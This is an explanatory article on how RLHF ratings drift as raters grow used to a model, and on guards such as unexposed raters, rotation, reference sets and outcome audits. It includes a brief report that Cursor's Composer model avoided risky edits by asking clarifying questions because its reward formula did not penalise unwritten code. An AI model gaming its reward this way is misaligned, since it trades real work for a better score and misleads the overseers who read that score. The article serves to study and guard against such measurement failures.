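# Unexposed evaluators and fixed reference sets as guards against performative feedback drift

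## Why a higher rating need not mean a better model

Performative feedback drift is a change over time in the ratings people give to outputs of the same quality, caused by the model being rated. It matters wherever developers use human opinion to train or judge an AI model. Large language models, for example, are usually trained in part by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters score or compare the model's answers, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and the developer then adjusts the first model until its answers earn high predicted scores. If working with the model has changed the raters, a higher average rating may reflect that change more than any improvement in the model, and a developer who reads it as progress will base the next version's training on that mistake.

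A developer can guard against this drift by bringing in unexposed raters, who have not worked with the model, or by keeping a reference set, a stored collection of outputs that raters score again at later dates. People working in educational testing, household surveys, advertising and medicine all encountered versions of the problem before AI developers did.

### The retraining loop

A developer releases a version of a model. People work with it for days or months and get used to how it lays out answers, how confident it sounds, and where it tends to make mistakes. Some of them then rate its outputs, either on request or by keeping or discarding them. The developer trains the next version on those judgments and releases it, largely to the same people.

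*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor completes one turn of this loop in about five hours when training its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into reward signals, updates the model, tests it for regressions, and deploys the result.

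The feedback loop can go wrong even if human preferences stay fixed. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a case where the fault lies in the reward model. The model in training produces poor answers that the reward model overrates. Those answers then make up the data for retraining the reward model, so retraining can reinforce the error. Raters whose preferences change are a further problem.

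*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave such loops a general mathematical form. A model is performative if deploying it changes the data that developers later use to train or judge it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. In the 2020 formulation, each possible model θ has its own distribution D(θ) of the data that the world produces once θ is in use. Standard machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

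A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the data its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so the developer has no reason to change it. But the ratings in those data come from people the model has already influenced. A mediocre model can therefore be stable once its users have grown used to it, because nobody has collected the ratings people would give after working with a better one.

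Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber. They distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest error when each candidate model is tested on the data it would itself bring about. They also split a new model's performance into learning, which is doing well on the data as they stand now, and steering, which is moving the data towards something easier to do well on. For a model trained on ratings, the average rating combines learning, which means suiting the raters as they are, and steering, which means making the raters easier to suit.

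A stable feedback loop is probably weak evidence that the model is good, because stability seems easy to reach. The original convergence proof required the model to have only a weak influence on the data, a restriction that Farina and Perdomo (2026) call "patently false in practice" in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. Their paper *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this restriction. It covers any learning method whose average loss catches up, over many rounds, with that of the best single model in hindsight, which includes common methods such as gradient descent. It shows that a random mixture of the model versions such a method produces approaches stability, however strongly those versions influence the data.

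### What a mean rating contains

Write R for the mean rating that group g of raters gives to version v of a model in period t. It helps to treat R as a sum:

R = Q(v) + S(t) + E(g,t) + B(v)

Q(v) is the true quality of the version's outputs, expressed on the rating scale. S(t) is the shared standard, meaning how lenient all raters are in that period, whether or not they have worked with the model. A higher S means more lenience. E(g,t) is the exposure effect, the part of the rating that results from the group having worked with the model or its earlier versions, or having seen its suggestions. E is zero by definition for unexposed raters. They may well have used other AI systems, and any effect of that on their expectations is included in S.

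B(v) is the version-specific error, the amount by which raters overrate or underrate a particular version. A version that explains wrong answers fluently will have a positive B if raters do not check the answers. Automatic rewards can err in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward formula did not penalise it for code it had not written. The formula scored these evasions too highly, and Cursor's staff noticed only because they were also monitoring how often the model made edits.

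Now suppose that the mean rating rises by 0.60 on a seven-point scale from one version to the next. The equation gives

ΔQ + ΔS + ΔE + ΔB = 0.60

where Δ stands for the change in each term. One reading is that quality rose by 0.60 and nothing else moved. Another is that quality rose by 0.15, and the remaining 0.45 came from some mixture of more lenient raters, a stronger exposure effect and a version that raters overrate. Both fit the observed figure exactly. So does a fall in quality of 0.10 beneath a rise of 0.70 in the other terms. Collecting more ratings from the same group does not help, as it only pins down the 0.60 more precisely; splitting it takes a different design, one that combines several guards.

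The unwanted terms can also lower a model's rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for blind comparisons, grew stricter towards models that had not changed. When S falls, a flat rating can hide a real improvement.

Some common practices already remove one or two of these terms. Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users over the same period, and found that edits from the newer Composer stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. S cancels because the period is the same for both groups, and most of E cancels if the groups also had similar histories with the product. The result still combines ΔQ and ΔB.

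### What the equation assumes

Educational measurement has long used additive equations of this sort to correct for differences in examiners' severity. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a form of it to ratings of text summaries. In that form, the log odds that a rater gives a score of c + 1 rather than c equal the quality of the summary, minus the severity of the rater, minus the difficulty of the dimension being judged, minus a threshold for that step of the scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted models of this family to annotations of hate speech by nine language models, and found that the language models differed systematically from human raters in severity, among other things. The equation for R is also additive, but includes terms for period and exposure. It is cruder in one respect,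 because it uses the raw scale and treats the steps as equal. The raw scale has a ceiling, unlike log odds, so a group that already averages 6.7 out of 7 cannot show a further exposure effect of 0.5.

Two assumptions matter more than this. The first is that exposure shifts the ratings of all outputs equally, which is why E does not depend on v. But people who have used a model for months may come to rate outputs like its own more highly, without changing how they rate others. Suppose exposure adds 0.10 to the rating of old stored outputs but 0.35 to the rating of the new version. An analyst who estimates the exposure effect from the stored outputs will subtract 0.10 and wrongly attribute the remaining 0.25 to quality.

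The equation also assumes that B is the same for every group of raters, but B could easily vary with experience. Regular users may have learnt that the model invents references, and so overrate a new version by only 0.05, while newcomers who trust the references overrate it by 0.25. The gap between the two groups then equals the exposure effect minus 0.20. If the true exposure effect were 0.20, there would be no gap, and the newcomers would seem to have confirmed the regular users' scores.

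Even when both assumptions hold, ratings alone cannot separate Q from B, because both depend only on the version. Separating them requires an outcome audit, which checks a sample of outputs against a result that does not depend on raters' impressions, such as whether code passes its tests.

### What the theory of 2026 adds

The picture so far might suggest that a strongly performative loop is bound to lose track of quality. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that it need not. Hardt supposes that the outcome the model predicts, such as how long people watch a video, has an average of αf\* + βf. Here f\* is a stable signal that no model affects, for instance the quality of the video, f is the deployed model's own prediction, and α and β set the strength of each. Retraining by least squares then produces the sequence

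f(next) = αf\* + βf(now)

If β lies between −1 and 1, the sequence converges to f\* multiplied by α/(1 − β). If β is 1 or more, plain retraining does not converge in this way, but a penalty on large predictions restores convergence if it is heavy enough to outweigh the feedback. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed size after every round also works, for positive feedback of any strength. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still ends up ordering items by quality, but slowly. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round, so it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size.

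This result helps with ranking more than with interpreting a rise of 0.60, because retraining preserves the direction of the stable signal, and so the order of the items, but not the absolute level. The stable signal also may not be quality. If raters have always liked long answers, that preference is independent of the model too, and retraining will recover it just as well.

Even the order of the items is reliable only when the model influences all of them equally. Suppose one item has a stable signal of 1.0 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while another has a stable signal of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.6. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 for the better item and 0.8/0.4 = 2.0 for the worse one, reversing their order. The first assumption behind the equation for R, that exposure shifts all outputs equally, is another form of this condition.

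Hardt also shows that, when effects are constant, a developer can compute the feedback strength, β, from two successive retraining steps. If the predictions move by 0.4 and then by 0.2, and there is no penalty, β is the ratio of the second move to the first, or 0.5. If the stable signal or the feedback strength varies over time, the ratio also reflects those changes, and identifying β from the loop's history requires further assumptions.

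In Hardt's model, the signal worth recovering is fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets people's preferences change too. In each round, a generative model offers several candidates, users pick the one closest to their current preferences, the developer retrains the model on the picks, and the preferences shift slightly towards the model's average output. When the picks are the only training data, the process can settle on any possible output, with the model producing nothing else and users' preferences matching it exactly. An early favourite tends to win. It follows from the paper's definitions that satisfaction is at its maximum whichever output the process settles on, so ratings collected at that point would be perfect and could not be used to tell whether a different output deserved to win.

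In their main experiment, an image generator retrained on simulated users' choices went from producing about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users initially preferred aeroplanes, and it converged on cats when they initially preferred cats. These runs show that retraining can amplify an initial taste more clearly than they show that it can change one, because the simulated preferences could move by only 1% of the distance per round and already favoured the eventual winner. When ordinary photographs from a fixed collection made up 90% of the training data, the mix of images stayed close to even from either start. These photographs are training material, unlike a reference set, which people only rate. The paper's theorem guarantees a single resting point when the share of user-picked data is small enough. At the experiment's settings, that share would have to be below one part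 in ten billion, so only the simulation supports the stability observed at one part in ten.

### Drift that the model causes and drift that it does not

Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a mixture of a response to the deployed model and an outside process that changes on its own. When the model causes most of the drift, their guarantee for retraining holds only if the model's influence is weak enough. When most of the drift comes from outside, that condition relaxes or disappears, but the learner has to track a changing target, and its accumulated error can grow with how far the target moves. Slow outside change does little harm, but erratic change can keep the latest model permanently out of date.

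How a developer should respond to a change in ratings depends on what caused it. If people rate the same answer lower than last year because they have seen better answers elsewhere, training on the newest ratings is reasonable, since they reflect what people now want. If people rate it higher because they have absorbed the model's habits, training on the newest ratings will reinforce those habits in the next version. In the equation, E represents drift that comes from exposure to the model and S represents most of the rest. The separation is imperfect because a model popular enough to change what everyone expects of software will also change S.

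*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors register a change in incoming data but cannot determine whether the model's own predictions caused it. For part of the data stream, the paper's detector replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at set intervals, and tests whether the data follow the reversals. Drift from outside causes should not follow them. In simulations, the method usually found the feedback when it was strong and the intervals were long, but did worse as the model supplied a larger share of the predictions. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, against a nominal threshold of 1%, so the method is better as a demonstration of the principle than as a finished tool.

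Developers can use four guards, each aimed at particular terms of the equation. Rotating in raters who have not worked with the model targets E, which is zero for them. Re-rating a fixed reference set targets S, since the stored outputs keep the same Q and B over time. Randomizing which overseers (raters whose judgments also steer training or deployment) see the model's suggestions targets the part of E that the suggestions cause. Tracking the ratings of unchanged items across model versions targets the combined change in S and E from one release to the next, which the developer can then subtract from the apparent gain.

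## Raters who have not worked with the model

Because the exposure effect E is zero for unexposed raters, a developer can estimate it in everyone else by comparison. The developer samples outputs from the current version, strips out anything that identifies the version, and gives the same outputs to two groups in the same period and under the same instructions. One group has worked with the model and the other has not. The difference between their mean ratings is

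R(experienced) − R(unexposed) = (Q + S + E + B) − (Q + S + B) = E

If the experienced raters average 5.60 and the unexposed raters 5.25, the estimate of E is 0.35. If the same comparison on the previous version gave 5.00 and 4.90, the experienced raters' mean has risen by 0.60, and the gap has widened from 0.10 to 0.35. Exposure accounts for 0.25 of the rise. The remaining 0.35, which is also the rise among unexposed raters, still combines changes in quality, the shared standard and version-specific error.

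The gap doesn't measure S or B, because each affects both groups equally. If everyone became 0.20 more lenient over the year, both means would rise by 0.20 and the gap would stay at 0.35. The gap would also stay the same if both groups overrated the new version by 0.15. A gap of zero therefore rules out only exposure as the cause of a rise in ratings, and even a large rise could have nothing to do with quality.

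The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of raters than on the number of ratings, because each rater's severity affects all of their scores. If severity varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then 25 raters in each group leave a 95% margin of error of at least 0.28 points on the gap between the groups, however many outputs they score. With 100 raters in each group, the minimum is about 0.14.

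The subtraction also assumes that the two groups would have rated alike if neither had used the model. This is doubtful for ordinary users, because those who have used a model for a year include many who stayed because they liked it from the start. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found that newcomers to Chatbot Arena were stricter from their first vote. A developer can avoid the problem by recruiting one group, randomly assigning half to work with the model for some weeks, and then asking everyone to rate. This gives a clean estimate of the effect of a few weeks' exposure, which may be smaller than that of a year's.

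### Evidence that exposure outlasts contact

Several experiments suggest that the exposure effect persists after people stop using the model, although most of them followed people for only minutes. A developer therefore may not be able to replace newcomers with experienced raters who have taken a break.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built a feedback loop around a task with known right answers. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad on average, but people chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65.33% of new arrays. Another 50 people first did the task alone, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time, and then did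 300 trials with the classifier. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs.

Participants gave their first answers before they saw the classifier's, so they could not have copied it. "More sad" made up 56.3% of these first answers overall, rising from 50.72% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.44% in the last. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, the share barely changed (50.6% alone and 51.45% with partners). Part of the influence came from the AI label, since human answers that participants believed came from an AI raised the share from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last.

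In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised the average error in their own estimates from +0.62 points, when they worked alone, to +2.66. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average size of their errors from 15.03 points to 13.48. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Asking experienced raters whether the model has changed their judgment is therefore a poor substitute for comparing them with raters who have not worked with it.

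The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After viewing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.20% of trials, up from 32.36% before. A control group that viewed fractals showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot do not establish how long any of these effects last.

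Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested people after taking the AI away, which comes closer to the position of a rater who no longer has the model. Participants decided which of two colours of cell was more common in a simulated tissue sample. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on those with a 40/60 mix of the two colours. In one experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without this advice, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. In the second phase, people who had received the advice misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for the others. In a further experiment, the rate was 33% for people who had just stopped receiving the advice and 7% for people who had not yet received it.

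The same habit appeared with samples that had equal numbers of each colour and so had no right answer. In the later experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 3.72 of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.65 for people who had not. About 81% of participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but participants completed the unassisted phase in the same session.

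The errors were also concentrated on the mix where the AI had been wrong. In the first of these two experiments, the two groups differed by 13 percentage points on that mix, but by only about 4 on average across all four mixes that had a right answer. People who no longer had the AI misclassified at most 2% of samples of any of the other three. An average gap between experienced and unexposed raters could hide a serious effect in the same way, so a developer should also calculate the gap for each type of output, starting with those where the model is known to err.

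Something similar may happen with real clinical models. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. The 2026 paper itself reports that warning people about AI error reduces the bias they acquire. Such a warning would be easy to add to raters' instructions, provided that both groups receive it.

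### Months of use: the colonoscopy studies

Evidence covering several months comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

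The fall is large, but doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could also explain it. The doctors also had the software for other procedures throughout the later period, so the result applies to unassisted work during continued contact with an AI and is weaker evidence about what happens after contact ends.

A Norwegian trial that did remove the software found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of the AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of procedures before they had the software and in 30.0% after they lost it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, but after it was removed, their odds of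 finding a polyp, adjusted for differences between patients, were close to where they had started.

The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. Their detection rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, with an odds ratio of 0.93 and a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as steep as the Polish estimate but is consistent with one of about five percentage points. The two studies also counted different types of growths. The software had not significantly changed the experienced doctors' detection rate even while they used it, so they may not have come to depend on it much.

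Other work suggests that people can learn from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learnt with AI later performed better, though the study included only six endoscopists. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews similarly mixed results for generative AI. In one set of experiments with 1,222 participants, people who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems than people who had never had one. But customer-support agents kept some of their productivity gains during AI outages. Undergraduates who had used generative AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and their advantage remained a week later.

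All these studies measure people's own judgments and skills, so applying them to ratings of a model's outputs requires an inference. If raters absorb a model's criteria, they will probably find outputs that follow those criteria more convincing. If they stop checking for themselves, they will miss more of its mistakes. Either effect would make E positive. How large E remains after weeks without contact with the model is unknown, but a developer could investigate this by adding a third group of people who used the model and then stopped.

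Exposure can also lower ratings, especially of work from other sources. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 adults to assess job candidates. Some participants saw a fixed set of real candidates mixed with several profiles that had AI-generated faces, chosen for their attractiveness. These participants rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness than participants who saw only unmodified real faces. Retouched photographs had no such effect, though the retouching was mild. If the same effect occurs with text, raters used to a model's polished writing may give lower scores to a rival model or a human writer, which would make the familiar model look better in a comparison.

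### The held-out labelers of InstructGPT

An early precedent in language-model training is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 adapted to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI then hired a separate group from the same vendors to judge the results. These "held-out" labelers had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test.

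Held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the model was not simply overfitting to the training labelers' preferences. Held-out labelers also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for training labelers, so new raters are not necessarily noisier than trained ones. But agreement within a group only measures consistency, and raters who agree with one another can all be too lenient.

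A related test divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The 2.8-point difference gives some idea of how closely a reward model fits its particular raters. It does not measure the effect of exposure, since all five groups had worked on the project.

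The held-out comparison tested whether the model's appeal extended to other people, not whether working with the model had changed the original raters. To test for such a change, OpenAI would have had to repeat the comparison as later versions appeared and the training labelers gained experience, and check whether the gap between the groups was growing. A single round cannot distinguish an exposure effect from a constant difference between the two groups of contractors, and the screening test had made the groups different from the outset.

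The main comparison was also insensitive to small effects. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and a modest exposure effect would not have reversed such a lopsided result. These were also comparative judgments, in which a rater picks the better of two outputs, rather than absolute judgments, in which a rater scores one output on its own. If exposure makes a rater 0.3 points more generous to everything, the 0.3 cancels when the rater compares two outputs, so comparisons reveal an exposure effect only where it favours one output over the other. A developer who wants to detect general leniency has to collect absolute ratings as well.

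### What rotation achieves

A developer can replace part of the rating pool in every round instead of hiring a separate comparison group. Suppose a share r of raters leaves each round and the same number of unexposed people joins. Suppose also that each round shrinks the gap between a rater's current exposure effect and the full effect to a fraction L of its previous size, so that a rater who has completed k rounds shows 1 − L^k of the full effect. If L is 0.5, raters show 50% of the full effect after one round, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

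Once rotation has run for a while, a share r of the pool is new, a share r(1 − r) has one completed round, and in general a share r(1 − r)^k has k. Multiplying each share by the effect its members carry, and adding up over all k, gives the fraction of the full effect present in the pool's average rating:

1 − r/(1 − L(1 − r)) = (1 − L)(1 − r)/(1 − L(1 − r))

With r at 0.25 and L at 0.5, this is 0.375/0.625, or 60%. The table gives the fraction for other values.

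| Share of raters replaced each round | Slow build-up (L = 0.8) | Medium (L = 0.5) | Fast (L = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 82% | 88% |
| 25% | 38% | 60% | 71% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rotation is thus a weak remedy at rates a developer might find convenient. With L at 0.5, the developer would have to replace two-thirds of the raters every round to bring the pool down to 20% of the full effect. Rotation also does little to reduce early drift. If everyone starts unexposed, a pool without rotation shows 50% of the full effect by the second round, and replacing a quarter of the raters lowers that to 37.5%.

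Its greater value is that it lets the developer compare new and experienced raters. Suppose that, on the same outputs in the same round, new raters average 5.00, those with one completed round 5.20, those with two 5.30 and those with three 5.35. Each increase is half the previous one, so L is 0.5 and the full effect is 0.40. The pool as a whole shows 60% of that effect, so it overrates by 0.24, which the developer can subtract from the pool's average. Without the breakdown by length of service, the developer would still have diluted the drift, but would not know by how much or how large it was.

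The calculation assumes that raters leave at random. If people who dislike the model quit sooner, the veterans will be more lenient than the newcomers even if exposure has no effect. The developer should therefore choose at random whom to retire, and record how those who quit had been rating. Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, face the same problem.

New raters also start to lose their unexposed status as soon as they begin rating. In the face experiment by Glickman and Sharot, most of the bias developed over 300 trials in a single session. Participants saw the AI's answer on every trial, just as raters see the model's work on every item. A cautious developer would estimate the gap from each new rater's first few dozen ratings and treat later ratings as those of a lightly exposed person.

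### When experience is skill

The gap includes every difference between veterans and newcomers, and some of those differences may make veterans better raters. A person who has worked with a coding model for months may know where its bugs usually occur. The accurate algorithm in the dot experiment improved people's judgment, and an accurate language model could do the same for its raters. In that case, a developer who subtracts all of E would discard the better ratings.

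*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to value raters' familiarity with the model. In its example, a rater chooses between two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. The short route is better if the car drives perfectly. If the car will still drive imperfectly after training, a preference for the short route may teach it to drive off the cliff. In the paper's simulations, preferences based on accurate beliefs about what the trained system could do usually gave the best results. In its study of human raters, simple prompts changed those beliefs and, with them, the preferences. Someone who has watched the model work is more likely to hold accurate beliefs about it than a newcomer.

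An outcome audit can show whether a gap in mean scores between veterans and newcomers reflects skill or leniency, which the gap alone cannot show. Suppose that both groups score 200 pieces of code, of which 150 pass a set of hidden tests and 50 fail. Newcomers give the passing code an average of 5.40 and the failing code 4.60, for an overall mean of 5.20. If veterans give 5.80 and 4.00, their overall mean is 5.35, which is 0.15 higher. They also separate passing from failing code by 1.80 points, compared with 0.80 for newcomers, so their experience has made them better judges. If veterans instead give 5.55 and 4.75, their overall mean is still 5.35, but they separate the code by the same 0.80 points as newcomers and are only more generous.

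The gap is therefore best treated as a reason to audit before correcting anything. The ambiguity remains for outputs whose quality no test can settle, such as advice or fiction, but the developer can at least ask both groups to explain their ratings and check whether the veterans are pointing to real faults that newcomers missed.

### Tiredness, distress and training

Experienced raters may also differ from newcomers because the work has tired them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's own analysis of people labelling small photographs found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between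 the first and second halves of their sessions.

Tiredness of this kind builds up over hours, so a developer can control for it by shuffling the order of outputs and comparing the two groups at the same point in their sessions. Distress is harder to control for because, like exposure, it may accumulate over months. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging over more raters would not remove the shift. They note that most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from ranking ordinary answers.

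It would help to add a third group of people who have spent just as long rating a different model for the same employer. They share the veterans' workload, pay and supervision but are unexposed to the model being studied. If they rate like the veterans, the job itself probably explains the gap between veterans and newcomers, but if they rate like the newcomers, exposure to the model is the likelier cause.

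Newcomers' judgments also depend on how they are trained. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the preferences people expressed by training them to follow a particular rule of judgment, and in some settings just by rewording the question. People in these studies judged sequences of actions, such as the route of a simulated vehicle, so the size of the effect may not carry over to rating text. Still, the finding means that a gap can arise because newcomers have just read this year's guidelines while veterans are working from memory of last year's. Giving both groups the same training immediately before the comparison would remedy this.

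If training uses the current model's outputs as examples of good answers, newcomers will absorb some of the model's style before they rate anything. Qualification tests can do more damage. A developer who admits only newcomers who agree with veterans on, say, 80% of test items will select people who already share the veterans' standard, and this alone will shrink the gap between the two groups. Test items should therefore have answers that do not depend on the veterans' opinions.

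### How unexposed a rater can be

Raters who have not worked with the model can still have used other AI systems. People who have never used one are increasingly hard to find, and they would make odd judges of the model. The effect of other systems counts towards S and cancels out of the gap, provided that the two groups of raters have similar experience of those systems. A developer can ask about this experience at recruitment and match the groups on it.

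Indirect contact with the model is more of a problem. People read its text in emails and see its pictures on websites without knowing where they came from, and the Stable Diffusion experiment suggests that even a brief look can shift judgment. Suppose the full effect among veterans is 0.50, and supposedly unexposed raters already show 40% of it because of such contact. The measured gap will be 0.30, and the missing 0.20 will be mistaken for quality or a change in S. As long as indirect contact pushes ratings in the same direction as direct use, the gap is a lower bound on the true effect, though it could be a loose one for a very popular model.

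Crowd workers who get their ratings from an AI system would undermine the comparison more thoroughly. A newcomer may paste each output into a chatbot, possibly the model under test, and copy down its score. If veterans do the same, the two groups will agree closely, and the developer will take the small gap as evidence that exposure has no effect. Agreement statistics won't reveal the problem, since raters who consult the same chatbot will be unusually consistent. One safeguard is to have a small sample from each group rate under supervision, without access to other software. If a gap appears between the supervised samples but not between the groups working from home, the developer has reason to distrust the online ratings of both groups.

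## Unexposed groups in surveys, advertising and medicine

Survey agencies and advertising companies have long compared people they have already interviewed or influenced with people they have not. Statisticians have proposed a similar safeguard for medical risk scores. These cases give developers some idea of how much a comparison with unexposed raters can show.

### Rotating panels and the unemployment rate

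The US government estimates unemployment from the Current Population Survey. Interviewers question each selected household monthly for four months, leave it alone for eight, and then question it monthly for four more. New households replace those that finish, so in any month about an eighth of the households are giving their first interview, an eighth their second, and so on. Each of these eight groups should represent the whole country, so their unemployment rates should differ only by sampling error.

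Groups that have been interviewed fewer times report more unemployment than groups interviewed more often, a pattern statisticians call rotation group bias. Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017) found in *The evolution of rotation group bias* that this gap had grown sharply over time, with a jump after the government redesigned the survey in 1994.

*Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) restates a result that goes back to Barbara Bailar's work in 1975. If every month has the same mix of groups, and each group's bias stays the same, the bias shifts the published level but not the changes from month to month. Suppose that households overstate unemployment by 0.8 percentage points at their first interview and report accurately at the other seven. The published rate is then 0.1 points too high every month, but a published rise from 5.0% to 5.4% still reflects a true rise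 of 0.4 points. If the overstatement at the first interview grows to 1.6 points, the published rate rises by 0.1 points even when true unemployment has not changed. Krueger and colleagues found that the bias has grown, so the survey does not fully meet the condition that each group's bias stays the same.

A pool of raters with a constant mix of newcomers and veterans gives a developer the same protection. Exposure adds the same amount to the mean rating in every round, so its effect cancels when the developer compares rounds. The protection fails if a new version changes its raters more than the previous version did, which is the case the developer most needs to detect.

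Changes in who responds can also cause the bias. Okubo cites a demonstration by Williams and Mallows (1970) that a gap can arise even if interviews change nobody's answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are unemployed. At the first interview, 90% of the unemployed and 80% of the rest respond, so the measured unemployment rate is 90/810, or 11.1%. By the second, the unemployed have become harder to reach and only 70% of them respond, while the rest still respond at 80%. The measured rate is now 70/790, or 8.9%, although everyone told the truth both times. Comparing only people who responded both times does not reliably solve the problem, because people find and lose jobs between interviews, and this can affect whether they respond.

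In the Current Population Survey, an adjustment for nonresponse accounted for more than a third of the growth in the bias after 1993. Krueger and colleagues cautioned that their data could not establish the cause, and suggested that repeated interviewing does not necessarily produce such a bias.

### Refreshment samples and dropouts

A refreshment sample is a group of new people a survey recruits partway through to compare with those it has been following. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) describes a US education study that followed 21,500 eighth graders until 2000 and added refreshment samples in 1990 and 1992. A rotating panel like the Current Population Survey provides the equivalent automatically.

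*Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) used refreshment samples to study an online panel of Dutch households. In February 2004, 7.55% of 1,734 respondents had heard of a foundation that informs people about pensions. A year later, the figure among those who answered again was 16.47%, an apparent rise of 8.92 percentage points. But in a refreshment sample of 701 people who had not answered the question before, only 11.27% had heard of the foundation. Awareness in the population had therefore grown by about 3.72 points. The other 5.20 points came from the effect of the first interview, differences between those who stayed and those who dropped out, or both.

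About 10.7% of the original respondents had dropped out. If none of the dropouts would have known the foundation a year later, everyone who did would be among the remaining 89.3%, and 11.27/0.893 = 12.62% of the stayers would have known it without the first interview. If all the dropouts would have known it, only 0.60% of the stayers would have. The effect of the first interview on the stayers therefore lies between 16.47 − 12.62 = 3.85 points and 16.47 − 0.60 = 15.87 points. Even 3.85 points is statistically significant, so dropout alone cannot explain the gap.

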